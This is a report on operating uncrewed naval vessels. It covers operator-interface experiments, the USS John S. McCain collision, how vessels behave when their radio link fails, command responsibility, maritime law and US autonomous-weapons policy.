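*Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations* (Osga, McWilliams and colleagues, 2013) reports the most relevant experiment, which tested 32 enlisted sailors at a US Navy laboratory in San Diego. Most came from detachments that were due to operate unmanned boats. Each sailor took one or two simulated boats from a host ship to a mission area, reported what they met, answered alarms and avoided collisions.

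With the existing display, sailors did significantly worse on every kind of task when they had two boats instead of one. Those with two took the correct action in 50% of the collision tests. They answered 38% of the alarms correctly according to one part of the report and 33% according to another.

The team then redesigned the display, laying information about the route and nearby ships over the camera picture so sailors no longer had to look back and forth between video and map. The share of correct responses rose to 84% for collision tests and about 65% for alarms. In a second redesign, the system announced alarms aloud, and sailors answered 95% of them. The boats were the same throughout, so the display had caused much of what looked like a limit on the sailors' abilities.

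The redesign couldn't give sailors information that the boats lacked. In the hardest collision tests, radar and the other sensors gave no warning, and sailors with the best display still missed half of the obstacles. Osga and colleagues concluded that boats might need better sensors and obstacle avoidance before one person could safely run two in crowded waters. Some newer vessels have obstacle-avoidance software. Only four to ten sailors used each display, and the missions were simulated.

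Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with 12 people, mostly officer cadets or serving military personnel. Each used one of four kinds of computer help to supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. The simplest was a table of times and targets, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Including waiting lowered the estimated capacity by 36% for the most automated version and by up to 67% for the others. Problems nobody had noticed caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Faster controls would therefore have helped less than getting the operator to look at the right aircraft.

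One kind of computer help led operators to neglect aircraft that needed them at that moment. It highlighted busy periods in the minutes ahead and suggested ways to spread the work, and operators became too absorbed in improving the schedule. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the basic finding fits the San Diego result, in which sailors answered far more alarms correctly once the system announced them aloud.

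In a more recent demonstration with real boats, one operator controlled three MARTAC boats and directed them to swarm a target, according to MarineLink's opinion article *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats*. Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy* describes what seems to be the same event in more detail. The three boats patrolled in zigzags while software aboard each one searched for simulated threats. When one boat found a threat, it alerted the others by radio, and all three closed in and kept formation around it.

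Neither article reports how often the software missed a threat or chose the wrong boat, or how often the operator stepped in. Ocean News calls the swarming fully autonomous, so it is unclear how much the operator "directed". The three boats also shared a single task, chasing one target, and an operator would have a harder job with three boats in three places, one of them with a fouled propeller. The demonstration is good evidence that the boats can coordinate, but it does not measure fan-out.

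### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Taking back control can fail even when the people involved are all in the same room. In the early hours of 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when its crew thought the steering had failed. The steering still worked, but a sailor had unintentionally moved it to the next console, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings reprinted by PassageMaker. Repairs to the destroyer lasted until 2019.

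The captain had noticed that the young helmsman was struggling to handle both steering and speed. He ordered a second sailor to take the throttles at the neighbouring station, the lee helm, while the helmsman kept the wheel. During the change, at 05:20:39, control of steering also moved to the lee helm. When the helmsman turned his wheel and nothing happened, he called out that he had lost steering.

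| | What the crew believed | What was true | What the equipment showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | It had failed | The lee helm had it | A small green label on each screen named the station in control |
| Throttles | The two still moved together | Each moved separately | The lee helmsman slowed only the port side |
| Rudder | Something was wrong with it | It was centred and working | An indicator read zero while the ship turned left |

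Miller, Rose and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica reported that the label was only slightly larger than ordinary printed text. Neither sailor realised during the emergency that the lee helm had control.

The ship had been holding its course with three degrees of right rudder. After the transfer, the rudder moved to the centre and the ship began to drift left. An officer then ordered a lower speed. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box that joined the two throttles, but according to the ship's logs, he did not. Professional Mariner reports that the port shaft slowed to 44 revolutions a minute while the starboard shaft stayed at 87, which pushed the ship harder to the left.

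More people then tried to help, which made matters worse. Sailors in a compartment at the stern could also steer, and from 05:23 control went back and forth between them and the bridge for 26 seconds, during which the stern station briefly turned the rudder the wrong way. According to a passage from the NTSB report posted in the online discussion *The Navy Installed Touch-screen Steering Systems To Save Money*, the captain heard that the helm had steering and ordered 15 degrees of right rudder. Control went to the stern again before the helmsman could turn the wheel.

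The ships collided about three minutes and 20 seconds after the helmsman's call. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. A large red button on the console would have returned steering to the helm at once, and the NTSB thought pressing it would probably have prevented the collision. The crew believed the button sent control to the stern, and nobody pressed it.

Steering could move so easily between stations because the captain had put the system into a backup mode 45 minutes earlier. In that mode, one station could take control without the other's agreement, while the normal mode required both to confirm a transfer. He had reasons to distrust the normal mode. Miller and colleagues report that the system had issued 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering and most quickly fixed. Going back to manual control felt safer to him, but he didn't know that the backup mode removed a safeguard,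 which made it more dangerous.

The backup mode existed so that sailors elsewhere on the ship could steer without the helmsman's agreement if a missile destroyed the bridge. Mixed fleets face the same conflict. A second ship may need to take over an uncrewed vessel after the first ship is hit, but a one-sided takeover by mistake would leave an operator sending commands to a vessel that no longer responds, and she can't see the other ship's console. One answer is to allow such takeovers but announce each one loudly at both stations, and to have the new operator say aloud that she has control and confirm it with a small turn.

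Investigators and the Navy emphasized different causes. In the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the probable cause is the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. The board also found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely. A Navy spokesman told ProPublica that there was no single cause and cited complacency and overconfidence. Singapore's investigators, quoted in Professional Mariner's *Report cites 'sudden turn' by USS John S. McCain before fatal collision*, found confusion over which station had the steering.

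How the steering was transferred remains unexplained. Three sailors denied touching anything that could have transferred it, and the Navy and the NTSB ruled out a malfunction based on the system's logs. Tiredness may account for some of the confusion, since the lee helmsman hadn't slept the night before. The design is open to criticism however the transfer happened, because a crew that could see at a glance which station had the steering could have corrected the mistake in seconds. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles and simpler screens on its destroyers.

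### When the radio link fails

Someone on McCain always had control of the steering, but when jamming or a broken antenna cuts the link to an uncrewed vessel, nobody does, and the vessel has to follow instructions given beforehand. Underwater vehicles work this way on every dive. For a surface vessel, there are three main choices. The risks listed here are based on ordinary seamanship, not on published navy rules.

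| Instruction | Where it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Open water, short interruptions | The vessel is easy to find and seize, and may stay inside the jammed area |
| Return to a set point | Long interruptions, a damaged vessel | It abandons its task, and an enemy can follow it to a ship or harbour |
| Continue within limits | Simple tasks such as searching | It acts on old orders, and nobody can call it back |

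Each choice also depends on equipment that the same attack may have damaged. A vessel that relies on a satellite receiver can't hold its position or find its way home if an enemy sends false signals. It might instead steer by compass towards open water, which requires less precise navigation.

A navy can combine the three responses. For example, a vessel that loses its link might hold for ten minutes in case the link comes back, continue its search for two hours, and then go home. Cummings and Mitchell warn that such preset plans are a poor substitute for an operator, and that a mission is likely to suffer if vehicles wait longer than expected.

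One argument for letting a vessel continue without contact is that jamming a radio is much cheaper than sinking a ship. If every vessel stops or turns for home when it loses contact, an enemy can clear a strait of them with a few transmitters, just when a commander most needs scouts there. A vessel that continues also stays within limits that people set. Navies have long operated submarines in a similar way, giving captains orders to carry out for days without contact.

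The comparison with submarines also shows the argument's weakness. A submarine captain who meets something his orders didn't mention can consider what the admiral would have wanted, whereas software only applies the limits it has. Suppose an operator tells a vessel to follow any fast boat that leaves a certain harbour, at a distance of 500 metres. The link fails, and an hour later a fast ferry leaves the harbour full of people escaping the fighting. The vessel follows the ferry, whose captain mistakes it for an explosive drone and turns into shallow water to escape. The vessel has obeyed every limit, but nobody thought of an evacuation when writing them. Adding a rule about ferries would not help with other situations that nobody had foreseen.

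Supporters of continued operation can answer that limits don't have to foresee every situation if they restrict what the vessel can do in any of them. For example, the vessel might follow and photograph boats for the first hour, then only watch from a distance, and leave after six hours. It would not fire any weapon without a live link.

Time limits help because the chance of an unforeseen event grows with time. If there is a 1% chance each hour of something the orders don't cover, the chance of it happening at least once is about 6% over six hours and 38% over two days. The right limit depends on how quickly the situation changes. Two days may be reasonable for a survey in an empty ocean but far too long in a strait where a ceasefire could begin overnight.

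This answer is convincing for scouts, whose mistakes people can often correct, but weaker for vessels that carry missiles. A missile vessel with its weapons locked is of little use during jamming, so its navy will be tempted to relax the rule. A wrongly fired missile can't be called back when the link returns, and who is responsible for it is a question of command.

When the link returns, an order that an operator sent before the interruption may arrive an hour late and turn the vessel towards a place that is no longer safe. Two ships may also try to take control at once, as crew on the bridge and in the stern did on McCain. The vessel's software should discard old orders, report the vessel's position and what it did while out of contact, and wait until one named station confirms that it has control.

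## Command and responsibility over crewed and uncrewed ships

When jamming cuts the link to an armed vessel, its software continues to follow earlier orders. A navy needs to know who gave those orders and what else that person answers for. Command is the lawful authority to give a vessel its orders and the duty to answer for them. Control, in the everyday sense, is steering the vessel or instructing the software that steers it. Technical support is the work of the mechanics and programmers who keep the vessel running.

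On a crewed destroyer, the captain commands, a helmsman steers on the captain's orders, and the engineers also answer to the captain. A commanding officer's responsibility is "absolute" under US Navy Regulations, and it continues while the captain is asleep. The officer in command of an uncrewed vessel might be on a carrier, with the operator ashore and the programmer at a company in another state.

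The American military terms "tactical control" and "operational control" add confusion because they refer to the authority to give orders, which an admiral can hold without steering a ship. An officer with tactical control of a unit can direct its movements for a particular task, and one with operational control can also organise it and assign its missions.

### Who holds what

Admiral Caudle's Fighting Instructions of 9 February 2026 set out how the US Navy wants to combine uncrewed vessels with its ships. According to the U.S. Naval War College's *Chief of Naval Operations Announces Navy’s “Fighting Instructions”* (2026), the plan adds uncrewed systems to the main surface, air and undersea forces so that the Navy can assemble a different battle group for each threat. Under such a plan, a vessel could change commanders several times a year. The table gives the likely arrangement in three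 cases, based partly on ordinary US practice.

| Case | Command | Control | Technical support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seahawk with a carrier strike group | Probably the group's admiral, who can delegate it | An operator whose place in the group is not public | Not public |
| A Corsair under Task Force 59 | The task force's commander, under the Fifth Fleet | An operator ashore or afloat | Not public |
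| A vessel whose software a contractor maintains | The naval chain of command | Naval operators, or company staff under contract | The company |

In an American strike group, the admiral usually delegates the fight against enemy ships to one subordinate and air defence to another. Either subordinate might control the uncrewed ship Seahawk, depending on what its containers hold at the time. No public document appears to name the officer who commands it, or to specify whether the captain of a nearby destroyer could order it home without asking the admiral.

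Task Force 59 belongs to the ordinary chain of command. Its commander answers to the commander of the Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, who also leads Central Command's naval forces. The head of Central Command answers to the defense secretary and the president. Outsiders can't see who did what on a given day. The public accounts of the July attack on Bandar Abbas, for example, leave out who approved the target and who controlled the boats.

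A new headquarters may complicate this chain. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. Creating the command requires a law, but the memo's signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. That option may soon matter, because Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress.

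The new command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain uncrewed forces, with "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the Army or Navy. US Special Operations Command, which has similar powers, trains and equips units that then usually take orders from a regional commander. If the new command works the same way, one four-star officer could supply a Corsair in the Gulf and another could command it. An order from Hegseth gave a third authority, over buying the equipment, to a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

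### When support turns into control

A company that maintains a vessel's software has no command over the vessel, but its updates can affect how the vessel behaves more than the operator's own decisions do, and the operator may not know about them. For example, an update might cut the distance the vessel keeps from other ships from 500 metres to 200.

American rules address part of this problem. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Pentagon software rules that took effect in September 2026 hold development teams fully accountable for code they write with AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must approve any AI-generated change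 that affects safety or security.

"The government's knowledge" is a weak safeguard if the people who know work in a contracts office in Virginia. The officer who commands the vessel should have to accept each update before it runs, just as a captain hears about a changed engine part.

Suppliers can also try to limit what a navy does with their software. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Hegseth had already ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use". The government argues that elected leaders and officers should decide how to fight. A supplier can reply that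 it knows best where its software fails, and that an officer's order cannot make the software reliable.

### A warship with nobody aboard

The law of the sea assumes that ships have a captain and crew. Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries external marks of its nationality, is commanded by a commissioned officer on an official list, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". Seahawk can easily meet the conditions on ownership and markings, but lawyers disagree about whether it meets those on the officer and crew.

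On a literal reading, a ship without a crew is not a warship, because "manned" ordinarily means having people aboard. Insisting on a crew also makes practical sense, because a foreign captain who meets a warship at sea needs someone aboard it who can talk to him and see if his ship is on fire or full of refugees.

A looser reading of the definition of a warship counts the remote operators as the crew and their officer as the commander. The definition doesn't require anyone to be aboard, and its history supports this reading. In 1856 European states agreed to abolish privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. In 1907 states set conditions for turning merchant ships into warships, including a commissioned commander and a disciplined crew. They wanted a government to be accountable for violence at sea, and an officer can be held accountable for it just as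 well when commanding remotely.

The looser reading becomes less convincing as one operator controls more vessels, or when a vessel is out of contact for two days. It is least convincing when the operators are company employees, because they are not normally under military discipline.

A small craft might instead share the status of the ship that launched it, as a ship's boat does. That suits a survey vehicle that sailors lower over a destroyer's side, but not a medium vessel that leaves from a pier.

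The US Navy's legal handbook treats uncrewed craft on exclusively governmental, non-commercial service as having sovereign immunity, whichever ship launched them. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines while the survey ship USNS Bowditch was trying to retrieve it. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back. China described it as an unidentified device that might endanger shipping, and returned it within a week. Few of the countries that dispute the American view seem to have published a detailed alternative.

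The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not bind the United States, which never joined it, or Iran, which signed but did not ratify it. In a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, both would have to argue from customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. The United States accepts most of the convention's rules on navigation as custom.

### Seizure and the right to fight

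Immunity is not limited to warships. Under Article 95, a warship on the high seas is immune from the jurisdiction of every state except its own. Article 96 gives the same protection to ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government work, so a navy's survey boat may also be immune. A boat that a company owns and runs, selling the pictures to a navy, has a weaker claim.

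Article 96 still refers to "ships", which the convention does not define. The argument in 2016 was partly about whether a glider two metres long is a ship, which another state has to leave alone, or a device adrift in a shipping lane, which looks more like lost property.

Immunity does not protect a vessel from an enemy in an armed conflict, where each side may capture or sink the other's military craft. If the United States and Iran were still in armed conflict in September 2026, Iran needed no legal excuse for taking the Dive-LD or for trying to take a Saildrone that month. A neutral state would have needed a good reason to tow either one into port.

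Warship status matters more for the right to use force. Under the traditional law of naval warfare, only warships and military aircraft may attack enemy ships or stop neutral merchant ships to search them. On the literal reading, a medium vessel with missiles in its containers couldn't lawfully fire them at an enemy frigate, even if an officer had carefully chosen the target. Ukraine's explosive boats and the Corsairs that struck Bandar Abbas may avoid this problem, because a boat that explodes on arrival resembles a torpedo, which needs no crew. The comparison fails for a 145-ton vessel that fires, sails home and reloads.

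A navy can easily strengthen its legal position on uncrewed vessels by naming one commissioned officer as the commander of each vessel, entering that name on the official list, and using only operators under military discipline. These steps would not satisfy a lawyer who insists on people aboard, but they would meet every other condition in Article 29 and give other states a named officer to complain to.

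### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

American policy also governs weapons that select their own targets, whatever the vessel's status. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, called the revision the first major update. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department's own article, describes the core of the policy as unchanged.

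Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can still stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Aegis in its most automatic setting is therefore autonomous, and a missile that homes on a ship an officer has selected is semi-autonomous.

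Designers of both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research group CSIS, notes that the 2012 version of the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". It says a colonel working on defences against drones was "simply wrong" when he said in 2021 that a person must approve every shot, which is how people often read the requirement.

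The directive requires realistic testing and controls that a trained operator can understand. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems such as Aegis are exempt from this approval when they defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 version also exempts supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vessels, as long as the systems fire at objects rather than people.

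Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. The deputy secretary can waive most of it for urgent military need (Breaking Defense, 2023), and officials would not discuss which weapons had been through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Because of this silence, nobody outside the government knows whether a missile-carrying medium vessel would need a review or has had one.

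"Appropriate" has no formal definition. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that American diplomats called the wording deliberately flexible in 2016, because the right amount of judgment changes with the setting. Some flexibility is reasonable, since an officer with 80 seconds to stop a missile can't study each target as closely as one planning tomorrow's patrol. But flexible wording also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

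In Tan's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the swarm is then allowed to hunt the tanks one by one, and whether the commander who approved the attack is responsible for what it hits.

The problem is at least as bad at sea. If an officer selects a group of four missile boats and they scatter at 35 knots, after 20 minutes they are no longer a group. Each could be anywhere within 11.7 nautical miles of where it started, an area of about 430 square nautical miles that may also contain dozens of fishing boats.

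The 2012 text also prohibited semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed vessels from selecting targets after losing contact, unless an authorised person had already chosen those targets. This rule did not apply to autonomous weapons that senior officials had approved.

### The directive in late 2026

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

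The Pentagon may have issued a new version without releasing it. In April it approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and includes a warning that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". Asked about this, an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing current practice, so both statements could be true. But the doctrine's account of future systems is relevant to a navy that orders vessels now for delivery in late 2027.

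Congress has considered writing a stricter rule into law. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). A committee's approval does not make the provision law.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of such weapons. Its criticism on accountability has some force. Garamone explains that those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. This gives several people a duty but doesn't settle which of them is accountable if they were all careful and the weapon still hit the wrong ship.

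### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by learning machines that nobody could predict or control. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. For an armed vessel that has lost its link, it runs as follows:

1. Someone must answer for each use of force.
2. A person can answer only for what she could foresee and control.
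3. While the link is down, nobody controls the vessel.
4. So nobody answers for the force it uses then.

If the conclusion is right, the requirement that someone be held responsible can't be met, and the vessel should not be able to fire without a communications link.

The demand that someone be held to account is hard to give up. Victims' families want an explanation from someone, and a navy that holds nobody to account has less reason to prevent the next mistake. A state can answer for the deaths in one sense by paying compensation, as when the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655. But that money comes from the treasury, so it does little to deter officers from writing careless orders.

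The argument that nobody is responsible for an uncrewed vessel after its link fails relies on two different meanings of "control". If control means steering the vessel at that moment, nobody has it after the link fails, but people can be responsible for things they don't control in that sense. Someone who lights a fire in a dry forest is responsible for what it burns an hour later, even if they can no longer control it. If control includes deciding whether to send the vessel, where, for how long and with what permission to fire, then somebody did have it.

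The usual reply is therefore that the commander is responsible for sending the vessel with those limits. A commander who loses the link can no longer control the vessel but still has command of it. Navies already think this way about mines, which have no operator after the crew has laid them. A 1907 convention requires anchored contact mines to become harmless if they break loose. The rule makes sense only if the navy that laid a mine is responsible for where it drifts.

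This reply depends on foresight, and the critic can object that an hour after the link fails, the vessel might meet something nobody had imagined. Holding the commander responsible for that too would make her just a convenient person to punish, but if she isn't responsible, nobody is, and a smaller gap in responsibility remains.

The defender can admit this and point out that crewed ships leave the same gap, because sailors also make honest mistakes that nobody could have predicted. A navy can shrink the gap by testing its vessels, because a commander can foresee the faults that testing finds. It can't escape blame by testing less, because it is responsible for the decision not to find out.

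Criminal law leaves a larger gap in responsibility. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software can't commit a crime, so when an autonomous system causes harm, there may be no subordinate's crime to hold her responsible for. A prosecutor would then have to show that she herself acted intentionally or recklessly, a much higher standard than a navy has to meet to dismiss an officer.

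The recent presidential order makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that passage concern privacy and civil liberties, so it helps less than it might seem to. The order also calls for military AI to be designed for controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Commanders lose that ability when jamming cuts the link to a vessel that keeps fighting.

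On balance the reply defeats the general argument, but it holds only for a commander who set the limits, knew the vessel's record and was free to refuse. An officer who receives a vessel with factory settings, a vague order and no information about its failure rate is only formally in command, and the people who put her in that position should share responsibility with her.

### A repaired vessel picks the wrong ship

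Suppose a medium vessel returns from a missile hit and passes its self-test. It still has the 8% risk of a hidden fault calculated earlier for such vessels. In this invented case, a sound vessel mislabels 2% of fishing boats as armed boats, and a faulty one mislabels 30%. The vessel meets 25 fishing boats on its next patrol.

A sound vessel has a 40% chance of making at least one such mistake (1 − 0.98²⁵), and a faulty one is almost certain to. The overall chance is 0.92 × 40% + 0.08 × 100% ≈ 44%. Anyone who did this calculation could foresee that a mistake was quite likely, though not which boat it would involve.

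If the vessel only takes pictures, any wrong label goes to an officer on the destroyer, who decides whether to fire. The gap argument doesn't apply because a person controls the shot. The case resembles the Vincennes shootdown, and investigators would ask what the officer could have checked.

Now suppose the vessel carries missiles, has permission to fire at armed boats, and sinks a fishing boat after losing its link. The commander who gave that permission is responsible, even though, as a defender of the gap argument would point out, nobody chose this target and nobody could have stopped the missile. She took a risk that she could have calculated, a 44% chance of at least one false target. The failed link is no excuse, because she knew that the enemy had jammers.

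Others may share the responsibility. If the clearance covered only unarmed scouting, the commander exceeded it. If the clearing officer approved every task based on one self-test, much of the blame is his. A technician who signed for an inspection she never made is responsible for that false signature. If the company changed the labelling software after the clearance, investigators should ask who accepted the update. A sensible rule would cancel the clearance whenever the software changes.

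Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the navy recorded the limits, the software version and the conditions of the clearance, and those records may be missing. In a GAO survey, three of ten officials on military AI projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) also reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

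An autonomous vessel can kill civilians even when everyone involved has been careful. Inspectors might use an independent test, and the commander might allow the vessel to fire only in waters she has good reason to think are empty of civilians. A fault that no known test can detect could still cause it to sink a fishing boat that has strayed in. Nobody would deserve blame, but the commander would still have to explain her decision, and her government should compensate the victims' families.

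An officer can excuse herself by pointing to a vessel's clearance only until she learns of its first mistake. If a vessel has an 8% risk of a hidden fault, and faulty vessels mislabel 30% of fishing boats while sound ones mislabel 2%, then mislabeling the first fishing boat it meets raises the chance that it is faulty to (0.08 × 0.30) / (0.08 × 0.30 + 0.92 × 0.02) ≈ 57%. If the officer hears of that mistake and sends the vessel out again with the same permission to fire, she is relying on a clearance that she has good reason to think is wrong.

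## Training, careers and the organisation behind the operators

When an officer learns that a repaired vessel has mislabelled a fishing boat, someone needs to find out why. That person must know the vessel's cameras and software, have permission to open them, and still be in the job when the fault appears. Without such a person, the officer can only trust the vessel's labels or keep it in port. Whether the navy has one depends on decisions it made years earlier about recruiting, schools, budgets and contracts.

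### The robotics warfare specialist

The US Navy had no dedicated robotics rating, or enlisted occupation, until February 2024, when it created the robotics warfare specialist. Under the Navy's order, *Establishment of the Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating* (2024), these sailors are in charge of operating and maintaining uncrewed systems "at the tactical edge", close to the fighting, and are expected to be experts in computer vision, among other subjects.

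Before sailors in uncrewed vehicle units had their own rating, they belonged to other occupations. A sonar technician could spend three years learning the faults of one underwater vehicle, then return to a destroyer and never work on it again. The rating lets sailors move from one uncrewed unit to the next and earn promotion for what they know about robots.

*Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating* (Correll, 2024) reports that petty officers and chiefs from any occupation could apply, but that the Navy expected most to come from existing uncrewed-systems units. The Navy also expected the rating to start "small and highly selective". According to a U.S. Navy fact sheet from the same year, new recruits would begin at the school for electronics technicians and then take a specialised course. The Navy planned to open a separate basic school for them by fiscal 2026.

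Master Chief Christopher Rambert became the rating's first specialist on 27 February 2024, after what the U.S. Navy describes as more than three years of preparation. Promotion exams were due that autumn. The Navy does not seem to have published a headcount since, so it is hard to say how far the rating has grown. In September 2026 Admiral Caudle wrote that robotic warfare "cannot remain the expertise of a small community", which suggests that the community was still small.

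The US Army has given a similar job to people of higher rank. Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026) describes its first ten robotics technicians, who are warrant officers, technical experts ranking between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. They program, build and repair drones and advise commanders on using them. Their 19-week course includes building drones from scratch that can navigate without GPS or radio. Their rank may help when they have to tell a colonel that his drones aren't fit to fly. However, a course long enough to teach someone to build a small drone would be far too short for a 145-ton ship.

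Chief Warrant Officer Jerry Brown argues that robotics can't be "an additional hat" for soldiers who already have a demanding speciality. Caudle, by contrast, worries about a fleet in which only specialists understand the machines. Both are right, but about different tasks. Few sailors need to know how to reload a vessel's navigation software, but everyone who stands watch beside that vessel should know what it does when the radio link fails.

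### Officers who alternate between ships and squadrons

The 2024 fact sheet ruled out a separate officer speciality within robotics. The surface fleet has instead added an uncrewed-systems path to the ordinary career of a ship's officer. *First SWO U Officers set to bring unmanned expertise to the Fleet*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that Ensigns Patrick Close and Andrew Xie finished the first twelve-month tours on this path in March 2026. They served at Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 1 in Port Hueneme, where they helped plan missions, led sailors and dealt with the companies that supply the vessels.

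Both then left for the basic course for new ship's officers, which is followed by an assignment to a first warship. Officers on this path alternate between conventional ships and uncrewed squadrons, take shore jobs in the same field, and may eventually command at sea.

Alternating officers' tours between crewed ships and uncrewed squadrons should help a mixed fleet. A destroyer officer who has spent a year with uncrewed vessels knows which of their reports to check and can explain to the captain why a vessel has stopped. The drawback is the long gap between squadron tours. If an officer is away for three years and the builder updates the software every six months, she will have missed six updates when she returns.

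The path will also be slow to change who is in charge. Ensign is the lowest commissioned rank, and officers usually need well over a decade to reach command of a destroyer. Until then, most captains and admirals in charge of uncrewed vessels will have learnt about them in short courses or on the job. Caudle has considered adding a commander for robotic systems to the staff of a carrier strike group, alongside the commanders for air defence and surface warfare, but he told reporters in February that "we're not there yet", according to Breaking Defense.

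### The development centre at Little Creek

On 24 September 2026 the Navy opened the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center at Little Creek, Virginia, under Rear Admiral Melvin Smith. The centre's three jobs are to develop ideas for combat, train sailors, and field and test new equipment (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). Its work covers aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles.

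Admiral Caudle explained the purpose in a message that Ceder quotes in Military Times: "A prototype is not combat power." He says a navy also needs a trained sailor, a reliable system, networks, logistics, maintenance, software, tactics, authorities and command relationships. If each of these nine things were in place on 90% of days, independently of the others, all nine would be in place on only about 39% of days (0.9⁹). Real shortages tend to coincide, which would raise that figure somewhat, but a navy that spent all its money on making the vessel more reliable would still gain little.

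The centre is to test systems at sea against simulated threats, with communications weak or absent. Ceder writes that the Navy will retire those that fail, though in Caudle's own words a failed system may be "improved, redirected, or stopped". Sailors at the centre train first, learning enough to use the systems in combat, while the staff develop courses for the rest of the fleet. The staff will also write guidelines for commanders planning missions in which a vessel may lose contact.

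Certification is the vaguest of the warfighting center's tasks. ExecutiveGov's *Navy Launches Robotic, Autonomous Systems Warfighting Center* refers to a "tactical instruction framework" for certifying and deploying new systems. Certification could mean that a type of vessel has approved tactics and a trained crew ashore. Certification in that sense would not clear an individual vessel to sail after a missile hit.

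Smith wants his centre to make sure that American forces "dominate" with uncrewed systems, but it will also help decide which of those systems to stop. Because the centre exists to promote uncrewed systems, it may be slow to reject one. It does not replace the Navy's separate operational test force, which offers some protection against this bias. Publishing the number of systems the centre stops each year would add further protection.

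### What GAO found and what the Navy changed

The centre is partly a response to a problem that GAO had described. GAO interviewed more than 200 officials and visited the squadrons and laboratories most involved with uncrewed vessels. It completed a classified report in March 2025 and published a summary in June 2026.

GAO found that senior leaders had recognised for over a decade that the Navy needed to reorganise, but that they kept leaving and their successors changed the priorities. A 2021 plan called for organising the Navy's work around capabilities, such as finding submarines, instead of particular craft. Four years later the Navy had not carried it out.

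Offices for aircraft, ships and submarines also set requirements and spent money separately. Suppose all three need a navigation unit that works without satellites. It costs $30 million to develop, and each office can spare $12 million. With separate budgets, each would turn it down, although together they have $36 million. The operator of a damaged vessel might then have no second source of position data to check.

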